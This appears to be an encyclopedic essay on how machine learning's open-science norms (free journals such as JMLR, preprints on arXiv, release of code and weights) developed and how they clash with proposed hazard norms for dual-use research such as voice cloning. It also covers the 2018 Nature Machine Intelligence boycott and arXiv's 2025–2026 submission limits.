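# Open science in machine learning and its conflict with hazard norms

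## What are machine learning's norms of openness, and what do hazard norms ask instead?

Machine learning builds programs by fitting them to data instead of having people write the rules by hand. Its researchers, in both universities and companies, practise a strong form of open science. They expect one another to post papers publicly, often before peer review, along with the code, the data and in many cases the finished model. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) gives two motives for this openness, which are to spread the benefits of research widely and to let researchers criticise and build on one another's work. Since about 2018, some people in and around the field have asked for exceptions when a result could help someone do serious harm. They argue that such results should be released later, in part, to fewer people, or not at all, but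 many academics have resisted.

The ideal of open science is much older than machine learning. The sociologist Robert Merton gave its classic statement in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), describing four norms that scientists feel bound by, now known as the **Mertonian norms**. Common ownership, which Merton called "communism", means that findings belong to the community and the discoverer keeps only the recognition. Universalism means judging a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. Disinterestedness depends less on character than on institutions, because scrutiny by fellow experts gives scientists good reason not to bend their work to private ends. Organised scepticism means suspending judgement until the evidence and logic have been examined. Common ownership matters most here because Merton tied it to a duty to publish and called secrecy "the antithesis of this norm".

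### From idea to weights

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews with members of the field to describe how a project commonly runs. The researchers train a model in a familiar way but change one thing, such as the training process or the model's structure. They then compare it with similar models on a **benchmark**, a shared task with fixed data and a fixed scoring method. For example, a university group might make a change that improves voice cloning, which is software that speaks in a particular person's voice. Voice cloning is a clear case of **dual use**, meaning that the same capability serves good and harm, because it can be used for translation and audio editing but also for phone scams and political propaganda.

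The group first releases its paper, most likely as a **preprint** on arXiv, a public repository. A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before a journal or conference has accepted it. The group also submits the paper to a conference such as NeurIPS, the most prestigious in deep learning. NeurIPS (2026) promises in its handbook not to reject a paper because a preprint with the authors' names is already online, and it tells reviewers not to look for one. It also publishes the reviews of accepted papers. Researchers also expect **zero-cost open access**, meaning publication that charges neither readers nor authors.

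Another scientist can read the paper and judge whether the experiment supports the claim. A skilled one can attempt a **reimplementation**, rebuilding the method or model from its published description without the original code or weights. Someone skilled with bad intentions could do the same, but most people with bad intentions will get only the idea. For example, a scammer may think of faking a relative's voice for the first time. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an attention hazard.

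Everything else the group might release is a **research artefact**, a usable product of the project (code, datasets and trained models) as distinct from the paper that describes it. Shevlane compares the code to a biologist's lab notebook. With the code and data, another group can attempt a **reproduction**, obtaining the paper's results again from the original materials, to check whether the improvement is real. NeurIPS now invites papers devoted to such checks. But the code also spares a stranger most of the work of building a voice cloner, if they can pay for the computation. For a large model, that may take many weeks and cost thousands of dollars or more. NeurIPS encourages authors to release code but doesn't require it. Its checklist accepts that code may be proprietary, though every submission must offer some reasonable way to reproduce or verify the result, such as access to a hosted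 copy of a large language model.

The norms of openness also cover data. Researchers usually train on public datasets, but if the group recorded its own speakers, colleagues will expect it to share the recordings. Others can then check them for errors and biases and train rival models on them. A stranger could also use them to train a model, and the recordings may expose the speakers. The conference is stricter about data. In its guidance on papers about datasets and evaluations, NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to make a new dataset public by the deadline for the final version, and warns that it may remove papers that miss it. Authors may keep an additional test set private so that future models cannot train on the answers. They may also vet users where the public good demands it, as with sensitive medical data, but NeurIPS calls this "an exceptional measure".

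The last item is the **weights**, the learned numbers, sometimes billions of them, that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Shevlane explains that researchers share weights because the best description of a model is the model itself, and because retraining a large one costs too much for most people who want to check it. But if the model clones voices, the same file that lets a colleague check its benchmark score also lets a stranger clone voices. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, notes that downloading makes it easier for users to erode or disable safety controls such as content filters, and harder for anyone to track misuse. The largest models are too big to run on ordinary computers, which gives some protection. However, once access to a technology widens, it generally does not narrow again, an effect Ovadya and Whittlestone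 call an "access ratchet".

How much skill the stranger needs depends on the layer. Code, data and models help people who have some technical ability but lack first-rate researchers. Finished software helps nearly anyone, and Ovadya and Whittlestone's examples suggest that packaging can matter as much as the discovery. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's facial expressions in live video, had existed for three years when they wrote, but its developers had kept back the code and nobody had turned it into an easily usable product. Researchers had been able to generate good synthetic faces for well over a year before websites began offering them at a click. Makers of fake accounts had often used photographs of real people, which investigators could trace by reverse image search. Now they could use generated faces, which have no original to find. The **marginal risk** of such a release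 is the harm it makes possible beyond what existing tools and knowledge already allow, which here is the added concealment and not the whole harm of fake accounts.

Machine learning has never been perfectly open. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) points out that few researchers or laboratories always publish fully runnable systems, and that they often leave out details needed for a straightforward replication. Shevlane adds that researchers at Google and Facebook use in-house datasets without sharing them. The reasons are often practical or commercial. Risk to society has no specific role in Shevlane's outline of the field's norms.

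### The range of hazard norms

**Hazard norms** are the expectation that researchers weigh possible harm before publishing, and delay, limit or withhold release when that harm is serious. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin, Clark and colleagues (2018) raised two of the ideas that others have since developed. They asked whether researchers could assess risks before publishing in areas of special concern, such as digital security, and whether they could share sensitive work as some commercial services do, by letting people use a system without seeing its technical details. They also stressed that research communities have clear reasons to favour openness.

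The mildest hazard norm is **pre-publication review**, a serious discussion, before release, of the harm a publication might do. It is the mildest because a group can hold that discussion and still publish everything. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of machine learning researchers, Zhang and colleagues (2021) described pre-publication review to respondents as a strong norm or policy of "informed, substantive, and serious" discussion of the ethical implications of publishing.

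More demanding hazard norms change what researchers release, when, or to whom. The voice-cloning group could publish its paper but withhold the model's weights. It could also delay publication for a fixed time while telephone companies make it harder to disguise a caller's number, as computer security researchers delay disclosing a flaw to allow time for a fix, or wait until someone else publishes the same technique. **Staged release** means publishing weaker versions of a model first and stronger ones later, while watching for misuse, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. **Restricted access** means letting chosen people, or users of a controlled service, work with a model whose weights stay private. Solaiman arranges the options for releasing models along a gradient and places examples according to how they were first released.

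| Level of access | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement and selected samples | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Gradual or staged | Versions released step by step over a set period | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
| Hosted | Inputs and outputs through the developer's own interface | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API (a channel for queries from other software) | More room for research, under limits and monitoring | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
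| Downloadable | The model itself, without some components such as the training data | OPT-175B (Meta) |
| Fully open | All components | BLOOM (BigScience) |

Models released at the intermediate levels of access can leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to release the weights afterwards, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Approved users can also share passwords, screens or files. Solaiman still regards vetting as a useful barrier, but one that leaves critical decisions, and therefore power, with the developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) addresses that last point by proposing that regulators administer the tiers instead of developers.

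The word "open" also doesn't specify what outsiders receive. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues (2023) argue that the benefits and risks depend on which components are released together. The order of release can matter too. One interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed opening a system in stages, starting with papers and the general architecture, then an API, and releasing the weights only once people understand the system's safety better.

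The most restrictive option is to withhold the result itself. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, proposes criteria for deciding when to prevent the spread of a finding, and cites computer security, synthetic biology and nuclear physics as fields that already debate such restrictions. Any such rule requires someone to recognise the danger in advance. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of dual use in language research, stresses that this is hard when a project's main outcome may be beneficial and its harmful use is uncertain.

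### Two tests for the same release

People who follow openness norms judge a release by whether other researchers can check it and build on it, while those who follow hazard norms judge it by what anyone could do with it. These norms conflict because the properties that make a release useful to researchers also make it easier to misuse. For example, complete, documented, working code is good scientific practice, but it also leaves less work for someone who wants to cause harm.

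The NeurIPS code of ethics contains both norms, one directly after the other. It says that authors should release models at high risk of misuse with safeguards that allow controlled use, for instance by requiring users to accept a code of conduct. It also says that authors who release artefacts should provide the information needed to understand them, including weights, so that outsiders can scrutinise and audit the work. A group that has built a voice-cloning model could partly meet both norms by giving the weights to colleagues who apply for them, but it would then be choosing its own auditors. If it instead hosted the model and let anyone query it, outsiders could test the claimed performance without the group's approval, but they would lack most of the information needed to explain it.

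Openness can also serve safety. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, observe that openness currently gives outsiders some view of the projects inside laboratories, which they need to hold those laboratories to account.

### What the two sides disagree about

Whittlestone and Ovadya start from a contradiction in the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI. The Declaration recommends restricting open access when misuse is highly probable and would endanger public health or safety, but it also says AI research should remain "open and accessible to all". Some people hold openness as a fundamental value and may reject any restriction. Whittlestone and Ovadya suspect that most disputes instead come from differing beliefs that evidence could in principle change. They offer no data on how many researchers hold which belief,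 but their hypothesis is useful because the beliefs they identify can vary independently.

Beliefs about risk concern how much harm misuse or restraint could do. Misuse might be catastrophic. Restraint might concentrate control over AI in a few wealthy groups and nations or, as their longer paper adds, cause public confusion or panic about advances that do not warrant it. A researcher can therefore take voice-cloning scams seriously and still think restraint is the greater danger.

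Restraint might not work. If the motive to build a technology is strong enough, another group will probably build and release it anyway. Two papers that look harmless may also be dangerous in combination, which neither research team could have foreseen. Defenders of restraint can accept both points and reply that a delay is enough if somebody uses the time to build defences. For voice cloning, that argument depends on whether telephone companies would act during the delay.

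Support for restraint can depend on what people expect of systems that do not yet exist. Someone who finds today's models harmless may still want the field to practise restraint now, because they expect much more capable models soon and think workable procedures take time to develop. Someone who expects dangerous systems only in the distant future, or never, sees restraint now as a burden with little benefit.

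Two researchers may thus both refuse to withhold the voice cloner, one because she thinks it is harmless and the other because he thinks it will spread anyway. A well-documented wave of scams would give her a reason to reconsider, but he would need to see a case in which delaying a release had worked.

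## How did machine learning come to insist on papers that are free to read and free to publish?

At the end of the 1990s the field's main journal was *Machine Learning*, owned by the Dutch publisher Kluwer. Academics wrote, reviewed and edited the papers, and Kluwer printed and sold them. The editors had several complaints besides the price, according to *The future's bright, the future's online* (Gavaghan, 2001). Kluwer budgeted a fixed number of pages a year, so papers that had already spent months in review waited months more for space in print. Robert Holte, the journal's executive editor, said papers could be out of date by the time they reached readers. Kluwer also kept the copyright and did not let authors post their articles on their personal web pages.

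Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at MIT, resigned from the board about two years before her colleagues. She was offended that the editors did the work that made the journal good while the publisher took the profit and a backlog grew. In 2000 she founded the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), whose articles anyone could read online. She took the model from the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, a free online journal that Steve Minton had started in the early 1990s. Holte had already shown Kluwer the same model, without success.

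### The letter of October 2001

Other editors began to resign in July 2001. On 8 October, Michael Jordan of the University of California, Berkeley, emailed researchers in the field a joint letter signed by forty people, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

The editors conceded that commercial publishing had once suited them. In their letter, which Jordan (2001) circulated and JMLR keeps as *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*, they recalled that papers had been hard to distribute fifteen years earlier, so a company that printed and mailed them gave authors the readers they wanted. Then the internet made distribution cheap. Authors still wanted as many readers as possible, but Kluwer now made its money by restricting access to subscribers, charging institutions $1,050 a year and individuals $120. None of that money went to the authors, so the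 editors thought authors should at least get the widest possible distribution. They also worried about researchers elsewhere in the world who might join the field if they could read its papers. They concluded that a journal should offer immediate and universal access "at a cost that excludes no one".

Holte, who had stayed, thought the letter misrepresented his journal. His reply, which the open-access campaigner Stevan Harnad (2001) forwarded in *Constructive response and policy from Kluwer*, said that articles were already "universally" accessible. Kluwer posted them free from acceptance until they appeared in print, and authors could then offer them on their own sites. A paid subscription mainly bought a bound archival copy, as it did at JMLR, whose printed volumes MIT Press sold. Holte added that Kluwer had increased the number of pages, bringing the price per page to within a penny of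 its 1996 level, and that a third of the board had not resigned. Kluwer (2001) then publicly promised libraries over 15% more content in 2002 for a price rise of less than 5%, and argued that income from established journals paid for new ones that might otherwise never start.

Holte had a point about the first of these concessions, because the resigning editors did not mention that Kluwer had agreed in July to post accepted papers until publication. His point about authors' own sites was weaker. In a message that Harnad (2001) published, Kaelbling wrote that Kluwer had allowed authors to post their papers only "a few days ago", just after the letter went round. The board had demanded some form of free electronic distribution for years. She said she probably wouldn't have bothered to start JMLR if Kluwer had held its new position all along.

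Harnad had been telling researchers that new journals were a distraction, because authors could make the whole literature free by posting their own papers. After reading Kaelbling's account, he accepted that Kluwer had changed its policy only in response to threatened and then actual resignations. The *Boston Globe*, in a November 2001 report that JMLR reprints in its history, also said the change came after the mass resignation. Kluwer's new policy still made an article permanently free only if its author posted it, while JMLR made every article free by default.

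### How JMLR ran without fees

Many people in publishing did not believe that a serious journal could charge neither authors nor readers. When Yann LeCun, a leading machine learning researcher, cited JMLR as an example in an online discussion, the publisher Kent Anderson told him, "You seem to believe in fairies." Anderson assumed that MIT was covering large bills and that the editors drew salaries.

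Shieber (2012), in *An efficient journal*, answered him by describing what JMLR cost to run. Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist, disclosed that he owned Microtome, the small company that by then printed JMLR's paper edition. The editors were unpaid professors, and the webmaster was a student volunteer. The founders had written their own software to manage reviewing. Authors typeset their own papers in LaTeX, a free program that computer scientists already used, and reviewers did what light copy-editing there was. MIT lent a web server that would have cost tens of dollars a month. The largest expense was a tax accountant. Leaving out the volunteers' time, Shieber estimated the cost at about $10 an article, which he revised to about $6.50 after Kaelbling corrected the figure for donations. He estimated that scholarly publishers took in an average of $5,000 per article.

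The low costs depended on unusual circumstances, as Shieber acknowledged. Computer scientists can build and run a website, are used to doing their own typesetting, and rarely expect pay for editing. Universities paid for offices. The lack of professional staff had a drawback, too, as the journal lost its tax-exempt status because Kaelbling had fallen behind with the paperwork. The model never suited print very well. MIT Press lost too much money on the paper volumes and gave them up at the end of 2004, after which Microtome cut the annual price from $400 to $200, as Open Access News (2004) reported.

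Some also doubted JMLR's quality. Shai Ben-David, who stayed on the board of *Machine Learning*, told the *Globe* that the editors of an online journal would always be tempted to accept more papers because they had no page limit. Holte said that famous editors could not substitute for a track record. JMLR soon built one, ranking first of 74 artificial intelligence journals by citations in 2002. It also became more selective. Pedregosa, Maharaj and colleagues (2022) found in *Retrospectives from 20 Years of JMLR* that the journal accepted 33% of submissions in 2007 and 17% by the time they wrote.

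Their figures also show that JMLR relied mostly on unpaid work. In 2021 it published 290 papers with the help of 1,938 active reviewers and 133 action editors, the senior researchers who choose reviewers and decide on papers. Its only paid position was a part-time editorial assistant, and hosting would have cost about $100 a month. But each action editor handled an average of 11.7 submissions in 2020, up from 4.5 in 2010, and authors whose papers went to review waited a median of 187 days for a first response. In 2000 JMLR had promised reviews within six weeks. "Zero-cost" therefore means that readers and authors pay no fees. Universities and companies bear much of the real cost through their employees' time, and the long waits are a burden on authors.

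Machine learning researchers publish so much of their work at conferences that a journal alone could not have made free publication normal. Conventional publishers charged conferences and workshops heavily to produce their proceedings. In February 2006 Neil Lawrence, another machine learning researcher, proposed that JMLR host proceedings online. His colleagues were sceptical at first, but the series began in early 2007 and later became the *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*. It now publishes the papers of several leading conferences, including the International Conference on Machine Learning. By 2018 almost all the major outlets in the field charged neither readers nor authors, and a researcher who had entered the field after 2007 might never have had to think about such fees.

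### The boycott of *Nature Machine Intelligence*

Springer Nature, which by then also owned *Machine Learning*, announced that it would launch a subscription journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, in January 2019. Lawrence and Thomas Dietterich drafted a statement against it, and many of JMLR's editors contributed to the text in December 2017. Dietterich, of Oregon State University, had run *Machine Learning* for six years in the 1990s and signed the 2001 letter.

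The statement went online on 28 April 2018. Its signatories pledged not to submit to the new journal, review for it or edit it. They went further than the editors of 2001 by also rejecting journals that are free to read but charge authors a fee. A student at a poor university can read such a journal but may not be able to afford to publish in it, and Dietterich gave this reason to Retraction Watch, a site that reports on scientific publishing. His second objection, reported in The Register's *AI boffins rebel against closed-access academic journal* (2018), applies to any payment. Academics write, typeset, edit and review the papers on their employers' time, and he asked why those employers should pay again to read the result.

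Signatures came in fast and then slowed. Asian Scientist reported more than 1,600 within days, and Retraction Watch reported 2,160 by the morning of 1 May, less than three days after the launch. *AI researchers boycott science journal* (AI News, 2018) gave a total of 2,366 on 2 May, and a *Science* report excerpted in *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (Price, 2018) gave about 3,000 on 15 May. LeCun, then the director of AI research at Facebook, signed. According to The Register's sources, so did 23 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, even though DeepMind had published its Go-playing system AlphaGo in *Nature*.

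Many signatories worried more about the *Nature* name than about another expensive journal. Daniel Roy, a statistician at the University of Toronto, pointed out in Times Higher Education's *Machine learning scientists protest as Nature moves into field* (2018) that publishing in *Nature* counts heavily toward hiring and promotion in other sciences. If the same happened in machine learning, young researchers might have to publish behind a paywall even if they objected to it. No individual gains by refusing alone, which is why Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University wanted senior researchers to act together. Dietterich told Gizmodo that the field gave nothing up by the boycott because it had no tradition of publishing in *Nature*.

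The publisher, Springer Nature, replied that the new journal could coexist with free ones and would connect machine learning with other disciplines. It encouraged authors to post preprints and share data and code. Its main defence was that a selective journal employs professional editors, who spend much of their time on papers they will reject, and that it is fairer to spread that expense "among many readers" than to charge it to a few authors. The two sides partly agreed about author fees but disagreed about whether the professional editing was worth buying at all.

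Springer Nature was preparing to sell shares that May, and Times Higher Education found documents in which it told investors that strong brands and high citation scores let it charge authors "premium" fees. This complicates the company's defence, because although its costs may well have been real, prestige also helped to set the price. Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded the preprint repository arXiv, called the boycott "a principled stand" but doubted that journals could be free to everyone. He said that servers are cheap, but systematic quality control takes labour, which costs money. JMLR's lengthening delays suggest he was at least partly right.

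### After the launch

Dietterich hoped that Springer Nature would either make the journal free or decide that it had no business in machine learning. It did neither, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* appeared in January 2019 as planned. According to *Springer Nature announces gold open access options for Nature journals* (2020), authors in the Nature research journals could pay €9,500 from January 2021 to make an article free to read, while the subscription route stayed open. Publishers call this arrangement hybrid, and University of Rome Tor Vergata's *Nature 2026 2029* (2026), a list of titles in a library agreement, still lists *Nature Machine Intelligence* as a hybrid journal. The signatories had objected to charging readers and to charging authors, and the journal now does both. The author fee has probably risen, since Manusights' *Nature Biotechnology APC open access* puts the 2026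 charge at that sister journal at €10,850.

The journal has attracted authors and readers, and by citations, at least, the Nature brand had the effect the boycotters feared. LetPub, a company that sells services to authors, lists 154 articles a year, about 38% of them open access. Journal Metrics' *Journal decision profile* reported in 2026 that the journal's articles from the two previous years received an average of 21.1 citations in the latest complete year. These figures are unofficial. In 2018 Christoph Lippert, one of the signatories, had remarked that no journal in the field had an impact factor, the usual measure of this kind, above single digits.

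It is unclear whether the signatories kept their pledge, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of their names with the journal's authors and reviewers. The number of articles doesn't settle the question, because the journal also publishes work from robotics and other neighbouring fields whose researchers may never have heard of the pledge. The journal did not displace the free outlets. JMLR and the conferences continued to charge nothing, and Schölkopf (2021), in *Message from outgoing co-EiC Bernhard Schölkopf*, still described JMLR as the field's flagship when he stepped down as its co-editor.

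### Tolls and hazards

The campaigners of 2001 and 2018 were arguing about who pays. They did not ask researchers to publish everything, so someone could sign the 2018 statement and still keep a dangerous model's weights private without breaking any promise. A paywall is also no use as a safety measure. In 2018 a single article in *Nature* cost US$22, a price that would deter some students but few scammers. A journal that charges for its articles can still help authors share their code. In its first year, *Nature Machine Intelligence* joined a trial that let authors publish working code for reviewers and readers to run. *Launch of Nature Machine Intelligence* (Petrowicz, 2019), a publisher's account, reports that many authors took part.

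Some arguments for free papers concern more than fees. Schölkopf wrote that AI was changing societies and economies, and that to shape it well "the world needs to know about the underlying technology." Anyone who accepts this has a reason to distrust a laboratory that keeps its methods secret, whether for profit or out of caution. But this is an argument for public understanding, which a free paper may serve well enough without the model weights.

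The campaigns also gave the field practice in collective refusal, which can promote restraint as easily as openness. Weeks before the Nature statement, researchers had announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over work on autonomous weapons. Crowder (2018) recounts that KAIST's president soon promised that the university would not research weapons that lack meaningful human control, and the organisers ended the boycott. The roboticist Ronald Arkin thought it "a bit extreme" to shun a whole university over part of its research.

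Refusal worked best where the other side depended on the people refusing. Kluwer changed its policy within days of losing two-thirds of a board it could not easily replace. Editors elsewhere still use the tactic, and Retraction Watch's *Editors of semantics journal resign, launch new journal after publisher 'ultimatum'* (2026) reports one example. Springer Nature could find other authors, so three thousand signatures did not stop it from launching its journal. Researchers who agree to hold back a hazardous method are closer to the signatories' position, because any capable group outside the agreement can still publish it.

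## How did posting papers before peer review become normal?

Free journals and proceedings made machine learning papers free to read, but readers still had to wait for them to be published. Selective computer science conferences typically accept 10% to 30% of submissions. A group whose paper is rejected has to wait several months for the next conference's deadline, and the paper may be rejected there too. Researchers call this "conference ping-pong". Sutton and Gong (2017), two computer scientists at the University of Edinburgh, suggest that groundbreaking papers may be affected most, because reviewers find them harder to understand.

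Preprints let researchers share a paper without waiting for reviewers to judge it. Physicists had worked this way for decades. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), the astrophysicist Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, recalls that in the 1980s the major institutes mailed out each week's preprints on paper, but only to their friends because of the cost of postage. String theorists later began emailing papers to one another, until the mailing list became unwieldy. In the summer of 1991 someone at the Aspen Center for Physics suggested automating it, and Paul Ginsparg had written the software by the next day. The system relied on reputation, since the early authors were professional researchers whose colleagues would notice a bad paper.

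Computer scientists got their own part of arXiv in 1998, when the Association for Computing Machinery, arXiv and others set up the Computing Research Repository. It attracted few papers in its first ten years. Researchers preferred to post papers on their own web pages, which were free to read but lacked arXiv's notifications of new papers.

In 2009 Yann LeCun argued that conferences should make all submissions and reviews public. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which he helped to found, put the idea into practice in 2013. It received 67 submissions that year and 647 in 2017, when anyone could read every submission and its reviews, including those of rejected papers. ICLR used OpenReview, a system that lets each conference decide how much of its reviewing to make public. Reviewing a paper in public requires making the paper public too, so anyone submitting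 to ICLR had to agree to early release.

### How common preprints became

Sutton and Gong measured the change across computer science. They listed the 82,427 papers that 63 of the most selective conferences had published since 2007, and looked for each one among arXiv's 177,129 records in computer science and statistics. They counted a match only if the titles were identical and the author lists shared at least one word. A matched paper had an **e-print**, their term for any version that authors put online themselves, before or after acceptance. For 2017 they also collected the dates on which conferences announced their decisions, and counted an e-print as a preprint if it was older than the decision.

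The share of papers with e-prints on arXiv rose from 1% to 23% in the ten years to 2017. Of the papers from 2017 with e-prints, 56% were first posted as preprints. The share of papers with e-prints varied widely between fields, and conferences also had different rules.

| Conference in 2017 | Policy on preprints | Accepted papers | With e-prints | With preprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML (machine learning) | Allowed | 427 | 65% | 48% |
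| STOC (theory) | Encouraged full versions online | 98 | 64% | 50% |
| ACL (language processing) | Authors had to declare them | 290 | 46% | 9% |
| AAAI (artificial intelligence) | Discouraged during review | 661 | 25% | 12% |
| SIGIR (information retrieval) | Discouraged during review | 77 | 21% | 0% |

Nearly three-quarters of the ICML papers on arXiv appeared there before the conference decided whether to accept them, while four-fifths of the ACL papers on arXiv appeared only after the decision. So machine learning researchers were using arXiv to publish their work, whereas language researchers used it to store accepted papers.

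The counts are probably a little low. Sutton and Gong checked 25 of their matches by hand and found them all correct, and they estimated that their method caught 94% of the papers it should have. But it could easily miss a paper whose title had changed. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, started instead with 141,961 computer science papers first posted on arXiv between 2008 and 2017. They searched for the published versions, using a language model to recognise papers with new titles, and found 66% under the same title and 11% under a different one. They found no published version of the other 23%, though some may have appeared in places the databases did not cover.

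Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. These totals cover every subject on arXiv and can rise because there are more researchers or because each one writes more, so they don't show whether the share of ICML papers that authors post early has risen from 48%.

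### The dispute over anonymous review

Many computer science conferences use double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know one another's names. This is meant to stop reviewers from favouring famous people and laboratories. A preprint normally carries the authors' names, and arXiv may send an alert about it to the people who will review it.

Both sides of the dispute could claim to help outsiders. Anonymity protects unknown authors from reviewers impressed by big names. But Sutton and Gong point out that preprints let small groups and researchers in less developed countries read the latest work at once and circulate their own quickly. A preprint also gives a dated record of who had an idea first, so an unknown author who has to wait months to post one may lose credit. Sutton and Gong thought the debate was spirited but rested on very little evidence.

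Conferences tried several compromises. PLDI, a programming languages conference, allowed preprints posted well before its deadline, because a wave of new papers just after the deadline might catch reviewers' attention. AAAI asked authors not to post during review, but many seem not to have known this. In 2017, ACL rejected without review any paper whose authors had failed to declare an arXiv preprint. From 2018, it also imposed an embargo that barred authors from posting a preprint under their names from a month before the deadline until the decision. ACL dropped the embargo in early 2024.

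ACL's embargo shows that a conference can get a field to accept some delay in posting papers, at least for a few years. But the rule was meant to protect authors' anonymity, so an author with a hazardous method could fully comply by posting the paper five weeks before the deadline.

### Why a conference's ethics review comes too late

Suppose the voice-cloning group posts its preprint the same week it submits the paper to a conference. Some conferences now send worrying submissions to ethics reviewers, but these reviewers will see the paper weeks or months after everyone else. They can ask for a warning or safeguards, or advise the conference to reject the paper, but none of this takes the method off the internet. arXiv treats an announced paper as part of the permanent record and considers removing one only if the submitter had no legal right to license the work.

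In 2017, almost half of ICML's accepted papers were public before the conference decided on them. ICLR had this problem with every paper, because submissions were public. If Lin and colleagues are roughly right, a sizeable minority of computer science preprints never pass peer review anywhere, so a conference may have no influence over them.

Reviewing a paper after it has been posted can still help. If the code and weights are not yet public, reviewers can press the group to withhold them. The prospect of rejection may also make authors think harder before they post. But a review meant to keep the method itself from spreading has to happen before the preprint goes up, when only the authors, their employers and any colleagues they consult have seen it.

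### What arXiv's moderators check

arXiv does look at each paper before the public can. *Volunteer Moderators*, its description of the job, explains that moderators check whether a submission is in the right subject area and is likely to interest professional researchers. They are not referees. On a typical day a moderator may screen 10 papers in about 10 minutes, and a paper that looks acceptable goes online without the moderator doing anything. Sigurðsson says that moderators look more closely at new authors, but that most of the time they glance at the title and abstract and often know the people involved. They put a paper on hold if it seems to be in the wrong category, outside arXiv's scope, nonsensical or simply odd.

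arXiv's published grounds for declining a paper include poor scholarly form, lack of originality, plagiarism, falsified content and duplication. They even include images likely to cause serious offence. They do not include the harm that a reader could do with the results. The list is not exhaustive, and arXiv keeps the right to decline anything, so it could refuse a paper that it thought dangerous. But it does not ask moderators to look for danger, and they would often miss it in the minute or so that they give each paper.

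This light checking suited the physicists who started arXiv. Ginsparg remarks in a *Nature* report, summarised in 72news.ru's *Число научных препринтов выросло на четверть за год* (2026), that a crazy theory of cosmology does no lasting damage if it gets out. Medical researchers have been warier. In a 2021–2022 survey, about 65% of physicists and astronomers planned to post most of their future papers as preprints, compared with fewer than 10% of medical researchers. Almost 45% of biomedical researchers said in 2026 that they worried about preprints spreading poor work and misinformation. Kent Anderson, the publisher who had argued with LeCun over JMLR, and his colleagues have called preprint servers a significant risk to society.

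Some evidence goes against that fear. The neuroscientist Ruslan Rust and colleagues used AI to compare about 73,000 biomedical preprints with their peer-reviewed versions, and found that the main conclusions had changed substantially in only 10% of cases. But they compared only abstracts, and they left out preprints that no journal had accepted, which are the ones most likely to be bad.

These worries are mostly about papers with incorrect results. A voice-cloning paper is dangerous if its method works, and a careful referee who checked the results would only confirm that it does.

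### The limits of 2025 and 2026

Machine-written papers have since led arXiv to tighten its rules. *Attention Authors* (October 2025) announced that arXiv's computer science section would take review articles, which survey existing work, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. AI tools had made such papers easy to mass-produce, and many of the reviews were, in arXiv's words as quoted by 404 Media, "little more than annotated bibliographies". According to The Decoder, arXiv had never officially accepted either type, but moderators had let them in at their discretion. Ordinary research papers were exempt, so a paper explaining how to build a voice cloner can still be posted there without the peer review required for an essay urging researchers to withhold one.

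The essay could still appear elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository soon reminded Stanford's computer scientists that it would host such papers as preprints immediately.

On 21 January 2026 arXiv tightened endorsement, its system for vouching for new authors. Until then, an email address from a reputable institution had been enough for most first-time submitters. Now they need either an earlier paper in the same field or the backing of an established arXiv author in that field. arXiv hoped this would reduce fraudulent submissions. It also began requiring an English version of every paper, which Sigurðsson told Physics Today would let moderators judge work in more languages.

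arXiv then introduced suspensions. On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who had helped to draft the statement against *Nature Machine Intelligence* and now chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit machine-written text without checking it. The evidence has to be incontrovertible, such as references to papers that do not exist or a chatbot's offer to make further changes. His reason, quoted by 404 Media, was that after such a lapse "we can't trust anything in the paper". A moderator flags the case, a section chair has to confirm it, and the author can appeal (ETV Bharat, 2026). Dietterich said that authors returning from a ban would need peer review before posting again, but in July Sigurðsson told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv would ask for this in a number of cases and would typically lift the condition after three reviewed papers.

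arXiv describes the ban as enforcement of its existing standards. Research integrity experts welcomed it, but some told Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that arXiv might be unable to police it at such a scale.

On 1 July 2026 arXiv left Cornell University and became an independent nonprofit. It had once run on a computer under Ginsparg's desk, with about 10 submissions a month, and it now needed nearly 30 staff. Its managers expected independence to make it easier to raise money and improve the technology. They told readers and authors to expect little change when using the site.

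The broadest limit took effect on 1 October. Each author may now submit up to two papers per calendar month and have no more than three under consideration at once. Rejected papers count towards the limit, but a paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it. Boboris calls the rule a stopgap. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how many papers a person could write, and moderators had to restrain only the few who went far beyond it. The Insider reports that the number of papers in the artificial intelligence category had grown more than sixfold in two years. It quotes Dietterich as saying that a fairly small share of authors submits many weak papers and takes up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. September's submissions had generated almost 9,000 support requests.

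The limit did not immediately reduce total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, another record. One month is too short to judge the rule, and the total might have been higher without it.

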